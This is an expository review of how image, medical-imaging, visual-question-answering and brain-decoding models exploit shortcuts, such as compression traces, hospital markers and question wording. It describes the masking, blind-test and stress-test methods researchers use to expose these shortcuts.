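Representations from CLIP had already proved useful for detecting generated images, a task CLIP wasn't trained for. Stojnić and colleagues suspected that CLIP's sensitivity to faint traces was part of the reason. They took ResNet50 networks from the compression experiment and classified each test image as real or generated according to the most similar example. The network trained on ordinary ImageNet was right 57.3% of the time on average over 19 test sets, where guessing gives 50%. Networks trained with p at 50% or 100% were generally somewhat better at this task because of the same sensitivity that made them worse at recognising objects. On images from the generator ProGAN, for example, accuracy rose from 69.1% to 71.4% at p = 50%.

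A faint pixel trace can thus be a correlate for one task and evidence for another, like the watery background behind a bird. Generator traces may not be separable from camera and compression traces. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on Stable Diffusion images, all compressed with the same high-quality setting, and found it about as sensitive to metadata as a network trained on real photographs. They suggest that the generator had learned to reproduce the compression and camera traces that go with each kind of subject, which would make some generator traces imitations of camera and JPEG traces.

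The gain in detection may also come from a difference in compression between the real and generated test images. Stojnić and colleagues followed a detection method by Ojha and colleagues, whose accompanying dataset is one of the six in *Fake or JPEG?* that pair JPEG photographs with lossless generated images. If the test files still had this difference, a network more sensitive to compression would have scored better without recognising any traces left by a generator. Repeating the comparison with all the test images encoded the same way would show how much of the gain remains.

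## Medical scans classified with the diagnostic region covered

When the hidden target is a diagnosis, the documented mechanism is usually a visible sign of disease in a known part of the body. Pneumonia clouds part of a lung, for example, and glaucoma hollows out the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Researchers can therefore cover that part of a scan and check whether a network still detects the disease. If it does, it may be using a correlate. Medical images have several, in addition to the compression and camera traces found in all photographs. Hospitals position patients and crop images differently, and their machines produce different contrast and sharpness. Staff place left and right markers in the image, and patients under treatment may have visible tubes or pacemakers.

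### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays very accurately. They often took the X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built such a dataset by combining 408 COVID-19 X-rays, gathered from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections then separated the classes perfectly, even if it had nothing to do with the disease. Networks trained on this dataset did well on new X-rays from the same collections but lost half of that performance on X-rays from Spain.

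DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left-right markers between images of the two classes. A marker typical of the COVID-19 collection raised the predicted odds of the disease, and a marker typical of the other collection lowered them. This had a larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image, which imitates a different framing, also raised the odds. However, some correlates carry over to a new hospital. Networks could recognise a patient's sex in both datasets, which would help them wherever infection is more common in one sex.

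Removing the markers would not have been enough, because the whole picture differs between hospitals. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) took about 47,000 normal chest X-rays, changed the contrast or sharpness of half of them, and trained networks to tell the halves apart. None of the images showed disease, so the networks could not learn anything about it. Yet on COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, the networks separated infected from uninfected patients with an AUC of 0.81 when trained on contrast and 0.84 when trained on sharpness. They did little better than guessing on a collection that drew both infected and uninfected patients from the same hospitals over the same months.

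Zhang and colleagues also trained one COVID-19 network on each of these two collections. The network trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on COVIDx test images but only 0.57 to 0.61 on three outside collections. The other network had an AUC of 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 on the same three collections.

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) went further and chose targets that an X-ray should not reveal. They trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans (AUC 0.63) or beer (AUC 0.73). *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, published by the researchers' own institution, Dartmouth Health, lists X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site among the likely clues. If people who avoid beans are more common at one clinic, a network that recognises that clinic's machine can do better than chance. The networks learned another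 clue when the researchers blocked one.

Treatment devices in a scan reveal a diagnosis that a doctor has already made. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a network detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The network was therefore less reliable for untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

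### Covering the lungs

To swap a marker or look for a drain, researchers must first suspect it. To cover the diagnostic region, they only need to know where the disease shows. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. The targets were pneumonia, pneumothorax, an enlarged heart, atelectasis (a collapsed part of a lung) and effusion (fluid around the lungs). They prepared five versions of the images and trained separate networks on each:

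- the complete X-ray
- the X-ray with the lungs blacked out along their outline
- the X-ray with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out
- only the lungs, with everything else black
- only the rectangle around the lungs, with everything else black

The rectangle hides the outline of the lungs, which a lung-shaped hole would still show, and it also covers the heart.

When Sourget and colleagues tested the networks on new images covered in the same way as their training images, all five versions performed well. For effusion, the AUCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. For pneumonia, the AUC was at least 0.74 even with the whole rectangle blacked out.

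These results should be compared with a higher AUC than 0.5, because simple facts about a patient already help predict the diagnosis. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the chest. The direction can be informative because staff usually take the X-ray from the front when a patient is too ill to stand. This model reached an AUC of 0.60 for pneumonia, 0.70 for pneumothorax, 0.71 for atelectasis, 0.72 for effusion and 0.77 for an enlarged heart. The networks scored higher for every diagnosis, so even the covered images held more usable information than these three facts.

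This partial-input test shows that PadChest contains correlates outside the lungs strong enough to produce a good score, but not that a network uses them when the lungs are also visible. Sourget and colleagues therefore ran a mechanism-removal test, giving partly covered X-rays to the networks trained on complete ones. For all five diagnoses, these networks did better with the lungs blacked out than with only the lungs visible. In the latter case, they were close to guessing or worse for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia.

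The networks weren't trained on images of lungs against a black background, so they may have done poorly on isolated lungs because the images were unfamiliar. But unfamiliarity can't explain a good score on images with the lungs blacked out. Those images don't show the visible sign of pneumonia, so a network that still ranks patients correctly must be using something else. When the researchers enlarged the blacked-out area, the AUC for most diagnoses fell sharply only once that area covered most of the image. For pneumonia, the AUC stayed above 0.5 until the whole image was covered.

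The networks might have found real signs of disease outside the lungs, so Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident to read 75 of the images. The five conditions occurred 35 times in the images with the lungs or the rectangle blacked out, and the resident found 2 of those occurrences. One was an enlarged heart, which remains visible when only the lungs are covered. The resident was the only reader, and also found some complete images difficult to read without knowing the direction of the X-ray beam. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the networks relied on signs that radiologists would normally recognise.

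Results on a second collection, ChestX-ray14, are also consistent with the networks relying on correlates specific to PadChest. For effusion, the AUC of the networks trained on complete X-rays fell from at least 0.85 to 0.72. The networks trained with the lungs or the rectangle covered had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63 across the five diagnoses. The test was less fair to these networks, because they had trained only on covered X-rays but had to classify complete ones.

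### Covering the optic disc

Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye from the Chákṣu dataset. Glaucoma shows in the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The disc has a hollow in the middle called the cup, which takes up more of the disc as the disease destroys nerve fibres.

| What the network saw in training and testing | AUC for glaucoma |
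|---|---|
| Complete photograph | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

The score drops to about the level of guessing when the optic disc is covered and is highest when only the disc is visible. A network that diagnoses glaucoma from the disc should produce this pattern, so the test gave no sign of a shortcut outside the disc. This is weak reassurance, though, because the networks had few training examples and did only moderately well on complete photographs. They may have missed information elsewhere in the picture that a better-trained network would use.

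An earlier study with ten times as many photographs did find information about glaucoma outside the optic disc. Hemelings, Elen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc*, used 13,551 photographs from a hospital in Leuven, Belgium, and got an AUC of 0.94 with the whole image visible. They then covered the disc with a circle 60% as wide as the picture and trained new networks, which still reached 0.87. On a public set of 1,200 photographs from elsewhere, the AUC was 0.87 without the circle and 0.80 with it.

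### When disease shows outside the expected region

Hemelings and colleagues do not regard this as a shortcut. Glaucoma also thins the layer of nerve fibres that spreads across the retina from the disc. Doctors can see this thinning in photographs only after about half the layer is gone, but the networks may have detected it earlier. Averaged heat maps, which show the parts of the picture that most affect the output, support this explanation. When the disc was covered, they highlighted the areas above and below it, where the layer is thickest and glaucoma usually does its damage. If the explanation is right, the score with the disc covered is partly legitimate, and the experimenters' idea of where the disease shows was too narrow.

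Age could also explain much of the score. In the Leuven data, 3% of the photographs of people aged 20 to 39 showed glaucoma, compared with 82% for people aged 80 or over. Given the sizes and glaucoma rates of the five age groups, ranking the photographs by age group alone would give an AUC of about 0.78. A network that could estimate age from the covered photograph would therefore get most of the way to 0.87 without detecting any damage from glaucoma. Testing on photographs from another hospital doesn't rule this out, because glaucoma becomes more common with age there too. A doctor can reasonably use age as a prior, but it isn't a sign of glaucoma in the photograph. Comparing patients of the same age would show how much of the score comes from signs of the disease itself.

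The same objection applies to chest X-rays, where fluid around the lungs can lie outside the lung outline. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) found that cutting X-rays down to a tight outline of the lungs made networks less accurate, while a looser outline partly restored their performance. The paper attributes the improvement to useful context around the lungs. Features near the lungs that merely correlate with the diagnosis would have the same effect, so we can't tell from this result alone which explanation is right.

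In *Mask of Truth*, the rectangle covers most of the places near the lungs where a real sign could show, the resident's reading tests whether a recognised sign remains, and the model without images measures how much age and sex contribute. The objection that real signs remain visible is therefore reasonable for effusion when only the lungs are blacked out, but much less convincing for pneumonia when the whole rectangle is covered.

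Training a new network for each covering controls for the unfamiliarity of the black circle. Hemelings and colleagues also trained networks to estimate how much of the disc's height the cup takes up. With the largest circle, networks trained on covered photographs explained 37% of the variation in this ratio, while a network trained on complete photographs explained 17%. With a circle a third as wide, the network trained on complete photographs explained none. That network did worse when less of the picture was covered, which suggests that part of its drop in performance came from the unfamiliar black circle and not from the missing information.

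### Heat maps and the right region

Covering the surroundings can't reveal a correlate that lies inside the diagnostic region. Sourget and colleagues suspected that the glaucoma networks relied on one such correlate, the size of the disc, which is easy to read from a cut-out of the disc but does not by itself indicate glaucoma. They tested the networks trained on the disc alone after slightly widening the visible area only in the photographs with glaucoma. The AUC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement and stayed there. This shows that the networks respond strongly to the size of the visible area, although widening it also revealed a thin ring of retina that had been covered during training. The test does not establish whether a network given complete photographs, with no black edge around the disc, relies on disc size as much.

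A heat map would not have revealed the problem. Sourget and colleagues used SHAP, a method that hides patches of an image in many combinations and calculates how much each patch contributes to the output. For the glaucoma network trained on complete photographs, the map highlighted the disc, but it would do so whether the network was measuring the cup or just the size of the disc. The map also highlighted the edge of the eye, where the three cameras used for the dataset leave different borders and text. On chest X-rays, SHAP showed that a network was using both the heart and pacemakers as evidence of an enlarged heart. Heat maps are good at finding objects that a person can recognise once they are pointed out, but are much less help with differences in noise or contrast spread over the whole picture.

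Hospitals might still use heat maps to warn of wrong predictions, assuming that these will come with implausible maps. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this assumption in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, using two networks and X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data and from hospitals in California and Hanoi. They measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest by dividing the chest's share of the heat by its share of the picture. If the chest fills half the picture and gets 80% of the heat, the result is 1.6.

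For one of the networks, a DenseNet-121 (the same design as in *Mask of Truth*), the median heat-map concentration was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every hospital, for both correct and wrong findings of disease. Using concentration to tell correct findings from wrong ones gave an AUC of 0.484 at the training hospital, 0.487 in California and 0.618 in Hanoi. The network's own confidence did better at all three. Chapagai and colleagues also combined the two measures into a warning, using data from the training hospital, where findings with more concentrated heat maps were slightly more likely to be wrong. In Hanoi, such findings were more likely to be right, so adding the heat maps made the warning worse there.

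The maps were less accurate at locating individual findings than at locating the chest, which is a larger target. Radiologists outlined 520 findings, and the hottest point of the DenseNet's map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for points that radiologists chose. The study shows that a plausible map is a poor reason to trust a particular prediction, but it doesn't measure shortcuts directly, since a network can reach a correct diagnosis through a shortcut.

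In *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce framing sensitivity, meaning a network's reliance on the border and background of an X-ray. During training, they penalized the network when its heat map had more heat outside the lungs than inside. They also penalized it when blurring the lungs, darkening them or shuffling pieces of them had very unequal effects on the output. In a DenseNet-121, the share of heat inside the lungs rose from 90.4% to 93.6%, and the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of cases found, rose from 0.899 to 0.931.

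Less reliance on framing probably did not cause this improvement. On average, less than 10% of the ordinary network's heat was outside the lungs. The first penalty applied only when more than half was, so it could have affected at most about a fifth of the images. Batchuluun and colleagues always applied both penalties together, so their effects cannot be separated. The training and test images also came from the same database, which pools X-rays from several hospitals, and contrast differences between hospitals would appear inside the lungs too. Moving or recropping the picture, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the collarbones, tests sensitivity to framing more directly.

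### Editing a disease into a normal scan

Covering part of an X-ray produces an image that no hospital would take, but a generative model can make a realistic change and leave most of the image alone. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a tool that takes a real chest X-ray and a written instruction, such as to add fluid in the lungs (edema), and produces an X-ray of the same person with that disease. They applied it to scans with no findings and recorded how a diagnostic network's predictions changed for six conditions. If adding edema also raises the prediction for a hernia, the network is probably treating signs of one illness as evidence of another. Sick people often have several conditions at once, so a network that relies on this shortcut can still score well on ordinary test data.

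Two radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited scans realistic. For the six conditions, the requested disease appeared in 89 to 99% of cases. Cooke and colleagues dropped two others that the tool added less reliably. In all four existing networks they tested, adding one disease changed the predictions for the others. They measured each change in percentile points, so a scan that moves from the 20th to the 80th percentile for pneumonia has risen by 60. For the network ElixrB, predictions of pneumonia and edema rose by 58 to 75 points. Ark+ relied least on other diseases, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for every other condition by 20 to 58 points.

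Not all of these increases are mistakes, because the tool sometimes adds findings other than the intended disease. The radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the scans edited to show edema, which is medically plausible, but also in 35 to 50% of the scans edited to show other diseases. A network that predicts an enlarged heart in such a scan may be right. A higher prediction for a hernia after adding edema is harder to explain this way.

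The editing process might also leave traces in the images. RoentMod relies on an image generator called RoentGen, and Zhang and colleagues had found that their contrast network could separate RoentGen's synthetic X-rays from real ones almost perfectly. Those X-rays were generated from text alone, though, and Cooke and colleagues found no major change in the overall distribution of pixel brightness after editing. Even so, ElixrB and Ark+ both tended to predict edema whichever disease the tool had added, as they might if the editing itself affected their predictions. To test this, researchers could run normal scans through the tool without requesting a disease and check whether the predictions still change.

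Cooke and colleagues also trained a network on both real and edited scans and compared it with an existing network trained on real scans from the same collection. On test images from that collection, the AUC for edema rose from 0.766 to 0.901. On PadChest, which had supplied no training images, the AUC rose by between 0.01 and 0.11 for five of the six conditions and fell slightly for lung masses. Other differences in training may account for some of the gain. The new network's predictions for diseases that the tool had not added also changed much less than the existing network's. But because each edited scan had only one added disease, the new network learned a new shortcut and tended to underestimate the probability of a disease when another was present.

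## Visual questions answered without the picture

In visual question answering, a model receives a picture or video and a question such as "How many chairs are in this room?" The hidden target is the correct answer, which the model is supposed to work out from the picture or video. But the wording of a question often hints at the answer, and some answers are much more common than others. Researchers can measure how well a model answers from these correlates alone by withholding the whole picture, whereas the medical studies covered only part of it.

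### Answers that follow from the wording

The people who wrote the questions for VQA, an early and widely used dataset, were looking at the photographs, so they asked about a clock tower only when they could see one. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that "yes" was the right answer to 87% of the questions starting with "Do you see a", and "2" to 39% of those starting with "How many". A model given only the questions scored 48.2%, while three models that were also given the photographs scored between 54.4% and 60.4%. A partial-input test that withholds the pictures is now known as a blind test.

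Goyal and colleagues then asked people to find, for each question, a similar photograph that gave a different answer. A model that reads only the question must get one photograph of each pair wrong. When they tested the same models on the paired photographs, the question-only model lost 6.8 points and the other three lost between 6.1 and 6.8, so having the photographs did almost nothing to reduce the loss when the usual answer was wrong. However, for 22% of the questions, such as what colour a banana is, people found no suitable partner among the 24 candidates they saw.

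### What a blind test misses

Developers now mostly run blind tests on finished models, to see how many questions a model can answer without the pictures. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this doesn't show how many more the model could answer after learning patterns in the benchmark. Its main example is VSI-Bench, a set of 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes. A program generated most of the questions from templates, such as one that asks for the longest dimension of a named object in centimetres.

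Their method, the Test-set Stress-Test, works as follows:

1. Split the benchmark's questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a text-only language model on four of the parts, giving it the questions, any answer options and the correct answers, but no pictures.
3. Score it on the fifth part, which it has not seen.
4. Start again from the original model and hold out a different part, until every question has a score.
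5. Average the scores and subtract the original model's score on the same questions.

The method extends the hypothesis-only tests of 2018. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*) trained a classifier to judge whether a second sentence followed from a first, but showed it only the second. It still got 67% right on a dataset where the most common label covers 34% of examples.

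For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Numerical answers can earn partial credit. *ReTAC* (2026), a paper on reasoning about videos, describes a rule that sets ten limits on the relative error, from 5% to 50%, and gives a tenth of a mark for each limit met. If an object is 100 cm long, an answer of 88 cm is off by 12%, meets eight of the limits and earns 0.8.

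Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B, a fairly small language model, and got these scores:

| Benchmark | Original model | After training on the other parts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (indoor videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (number, position and depth of objects) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (questions chosen to need the picture) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME (videos on many subjects) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
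| MMMU (college-level questions) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The gains are calculated from unrounded scores. Training added 13.6 points on the multiple-choice questions of VSI-Bench, compared with 5.4 on MMStar. A blind test would have made the two look about equally safe, because the original model scored 25.5 on the VSI-Bench questions.

On MMMU, by contrast, training on the questions hardly helped, yet GPT-4o, a much stronger model, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the pictures. It presumably used knowledge it already had, just as a model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" from text about refrigerators in its training data. Results for another model, LLaVA-OneVision, fit this explanation. Versions with larger language models, which tend to contain more knowledge, got higher blind scores on MMMU but not on VSI-Bench.

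The subtraction in the last step imperfectly separates such knowledge from what the model learns from the benchmark. For example, a model may know roughly how big a dishwasher is and learn from the other questions how to turn this into the expected number. The gain also depends on the scoring rule. On MMMU, it is 5.4 points instead of −0.7 if the score counts only whether the model's first choice is correct. The gain on CV-Bench ranged from about 13 to 18 points when Brown and colleagues repeated the training or divided the questions differently.

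Training on some questions about a room could also help a model answer other questions about the same room. Brown and colleagues checked this by keeping all the questions about a scene in the same part of the data, a held-out-group test. The gain on VSI-Bench fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of what the model learned applied to rooms it had read nothing about.

### What there is to learn

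In VSI-Bench, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". A model that always says "2" gets full marks on these and a score of 0.4 on questions where the true number is 3. Some CV-Bench questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one.

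Object sizes are also predictable. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench measure 90.4 cm on average, with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so an answer of 90 is usually within the strictest limit of 5%. Radiators average 146.3 cm with a standard deviation of 110.4 cm, so their average is nearly useless as an answer. Brown and colleagues gave a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, the object's name and a few statistics about objects of that kind in the other questions. It scored 61.4% on the size questions, while a baseline that relies on the most frequent answer scored 29.9%. Nearly all of its success came from the typical size of that kind of object.

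The typical size of a dishwasher is a reasonable prior, and a person estimating a dishwasher's size from a video would use it too. This prior is a problem here because the benchmark should measure a model's visual ability. Brown and colleagues therefore let the designer decide whether to vary the answers to a predictable question, rewrite the question or accept it.

### How much of a training gain needs the video

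The stress test gives its text-only model correct answers from the benchmark itself, which an honest developer would not train on. But developers do train on similar questions, which can have the same regularities. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to write 10,000 questions about other rooms and trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model, on them. Its VSI-Bench score rose 20.4 points with the videos, from 36.7 to 57.1, and 18.8 points without them, from 25.9 to 44.7.

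That leaves 1.6 points, or about 8% of the gain, that depend on seeing the video. A model without any video would have improved almost as much, so the higher score with video does not by itself show that the model became much better at judging space.

The 8% is the part of the gain that disappears when the video is removed, and it may understate how much of the gain came from using the video. Suppose the trained model measures a dishwasher in the video and correctly answers 90, but would also have answered 90 without the video. That answer counts towards both scores, so subtracting one from the other attributes none of it to the video.

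### Removing the predictable questions

Brown and colleagues also made a smaller version of VSI-Bench. They wrote filters for each type of question, based only on statistics of the answers, and removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. On the remaining 2,362, the trained LLaVA-Video-7B scored 48.7 with the videos and 32.0 without them. Both scores were lower than on the full benchmark, but the score without videos fell further, so the gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. On the smaller version, training on the 10,000 similar questions raised the score by 17.4 points with the videos and 11.7 without, so 5.7 points, or a third of the gain, depended on the videos.

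Removing more than half of a benchmark could change the gap by accident. As a control, Brown and colleagues removed the same share of questions at random, ten times over, and averaged the results. They did this for a second model too, Cambrian-S, which its developers built for spatial reasoning:

| Gap between scores with and without video | Full benchmark | Random removal | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|
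| LLaVA-Video-7B after training | 12.4 | 12.4 | 16.7 |
| Cambrian-S | 19.2 | 19.4 | 26.0 |

The widening therefore depends on which questions are removed. However, the filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Random removal doesn't reproduce this change. An automatic version of the filtering that removed the same share of every question type widened LLaVA-Video-7B's gap to 14.1 points, compared with 12.2 for random removal, so part of the effect remains when the mix stays the same.

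The filters changed the gap by −0.5 to +2.2 points in five other models, which had lower blind scores on the full benchmark. This makes sense if those models had learned fewer of the regularities, so the filters affected them less.

Removing questions can also create new regularities. Gururangan and colleagues give an example from their sentence pairs, where the word "no" is a strong sign of a contradiction. Deleting all the contradictions that contain "no" would make the word a sign that a pair is not a contradiction. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the stress test on their smaller benchmark, so nobody knows how much a text-only model could still learn from it.

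From the start, some new benchmarks have been hard to answer without the pictures. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6-astra scored 53.6% on 522 tasks with the pictures and other media, and 6.6% without them. It passed 67 tasks in at least one of three blind attempts but only 4 in all three, which suggests that most of its blind passes were lucky guesses. But the test used a finished model without further training, so it does not rule out regularities that a model could learn from similar tasks.

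### Medical questions with the images withheld

The text of a medical question often describes the patient, and a doctor could sometimes make the diagnosis from the description alone. To exclude such questions, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, picked 175 that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image, from a set based on the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Many did little more than ask for the diagnosis. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the images and 37.7% without them, while guessing among the five options would give 20%.

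When Gu and colleagues then replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without the images fell to 20%, although the correct answer was still on the list. Its score with the images rose to 90.9%, because the wrong options were now easy to rule out. So the clue must have involved the original set of options. Perhaps the correct one stood out from the others, or perhaps the same set was in GPT-5's training data. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, Pokrywka, Grzybowski and Lasik (2026) similarly found that models did better than guessing on specialist exams when given only the answer options, without the image or the question.

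*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on six benchmarks, three of them medical, and found that the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average without the images. This ratio somewhat overstates how well the models do without images because it includes lucky guesses. On the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM, for example, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with the images and 43.9% without, which is 67% of its accuracy. Guessing among the five options would give 20%, so GPT-5.1 beat guessing by 45.5 points with the images and by 23.9 points without them, keeping a little over half of its advantage.

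They also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from *ReXVQA* (2025), a benchmark of about 696,000 questions on chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out test questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. This resembles the stress test, except that the training questions came from the benchmark's public training set. The comparison with people is less reliable, since the benchmark's study of human readers involved three radiology residents and 200 cases.

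The prompt also affects a blind score. On all three benchmarks where Asadi and colleagues tried both approaches, GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they left the image out without telling it. They suggest that the instruction makes the model more cautious and keeps it from using subtler patterns, but they did not examine its internal activity. Whatever the reason, a blind test that asks for a guess can underestimate how much a model gets from the text.

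Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image. This lowered GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Part of this drop comes from the selection itself, which removes every question a model answered correctly without the image, even by luck, and keeps those where the text led it to a wrong answer. A model that gave the same answers with and without the images would score zero on the remaining questions. Brown and colleagues avoided this problem by using answer statistics to choose questions, instead of the answers that the models they later tested gave without images.

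### When a model could answer blind but looks anyway

As with the covered X-rays, a high blind score doesn't show that a model ignores the picture when it has one. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) made this objection in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* and tested it on pairs of sentences. They took pairs that simple models had labelled correctly, mostly from the second sentence alone, and rewrote the first sentence to change the correct label. In one pair, the second sentence describes a girl riding her ox in a desert. The first sentence originally put her in a green field, and they changed it to put her on an ox in the Sahara.

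A model that ignored the first sentence would have kept its old answers and got the edited pairs wrong. The tested model, which had trained on complete pairs, was right 76 to 90% of the time for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% of the time for the sixth. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) later covered more tasks and datasets and found that some models trained on complete inputs may still rely on the partial cue, depending on the task and the data.

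The same approach works with pictures. Gu and colleagues took 40 medical questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5 had scored 83.3% with the original images. If it had ignored the images, it would have repeated its answers and scored at most 16.7% with the new ones. It scored 51.7%, so it was using the image in many cases. Gu and colleagues stress the 31.6-point drop and take it as a sign that the model combines image and text poorly, but they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read.

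Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, added a control for changes that have nothing to do with the disease. They asked yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then swapped each X-ray for another patient's. In one version, the new patient had the opposite diagnosis for the finding in question. In the other, the diagnosis was the same and only the patient changed. The table shows how often three models changed an answer that had been correct:

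| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Changed when the diagnosis was opposite | Changed when the diagnosis was the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 15.0% | 13.6% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |

A text-only model scored 55.3% on the questions it answered, only 2.9 points below MedGemma-1.5-4B. MedGemma's answers clearly depended on what the X-rays showed, although a blind comparison would suggest that it hardly used them. It still kept nearly half of its correct answers when the new X-ray made them wrong. Mistral's answers changed about equally often in both versions, so it was reacting to the image but not to the disease. Every answer LLaVA-Med gave was yes.

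## Images reconstructed from brain scans

A brain decoder is meant to work back from a scan of a person's brain activity to the picture they were viewing. In 2023, decoders built on text-to-image generators began to produce sharp, realistic pictures that often showed what the person had seen. But a realistic picture is weak evidence that the decoder has learned the intended inverse, because these generators produce realistic pictures whatever the scan contains.

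### From brain activity to a picture

Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The signal is noisy. *The Pictorial Cortex* (2026) notes that the same picture can evoke very different responses in different people, and even in the same person at different times. Scanning is also slow and expensive, so decoders have far fewer training examples than ordinary image models.

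For this reason, most decoders have two parts, a translator and a generator. *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* (Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa, 2025) describes both. The translator converts the voxel values into image features, the numbers another network uses to represent a picture. The generator then draws a picture from these features. Only the translator has to learn from brain scans, since the generator can be an existing network. *Naturalistic stimulus reconstruction from fMRI*, an introduction to the method, describes a version that runs on Google's free computing service.

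Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues re-tested two decoders of this kind in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024; published in *Neural Networks* in 2025). One is from Takagi and Nishimoto's *High-resolution image reconstruction with latent diffusion models from human brain activity*. The other, Brain-Diffuser, is from Ozcelik and VanRullen's *Natural scene reconstruction from fMRI signals using generative latent diffusion* (2023). Each decoder's translator predicts features for a rough first draft of the picture, and CLIP features that describe what the picture shows. In training, the CLIP text features come from captions people wrote for the pictures, but at test time the translator has to predict them from the scan.

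For comparison, Shirakawa and colleagues also tested iCNN, an older method from *Deep image reconstruction from human brain activity* (Shen, Horikawa and colleagues, 2019). Its translator predicts how the layers of VGG19, an object-recognition network, would respond to the picture. Its generator then adjusts an image step by step until VGG19's responses match the prediction. Kamitani is the senior author of both papers, so the critics were not neutral about this method.

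### Good results on familiar kinds of picture

Both newer decoders were developed on the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people viewed thousands of everyday photographs. Shirakawa and colleagues largely reproduced the published results. Brain-Diffuser captured most of the layout and content of the test pictures, and Takagi and Nishimoto's decoder captured the content, though a little less well than in the original paper.

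They then trained both decoders on Deeprecon, a dataset Shen and colleagues had collected for iCNN. Its test images include photographs from categories absent from the training data, as well as simple geometric shapes. The newer decoders still produced realistic pictures, but these resembled the targets much less. Even when the person had looked at a plain shape, the decoders produced a realistic picture that looked very different from it. iCNN's pictures resembled the targets on both datasets.

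The two datasets differ in size as well as in their categories. Deeprecon has 1,200 training pictures, while the Natural Scenes Dataset participant whose scans Shirakawa and colleagues used had 8,859. Some of the drop could therefore come from a shortage of data, although iCNN's results show that the Deeprecon scans contain usable information. Tests within the Natural Scenes Dataset avoid this problem.

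Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the CLIP text features of that dataset's pictures and found about 40 clusters, each describable by a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The training and test pictures shared these clusters. For individual test pictures, they also found training pictures with a very similar subject and layout. A decoder could therefore do well by recognising the cluster and letting the generator draw a typical member. Its accuracy would then depend on how closely the test picture resembles the training pictures.

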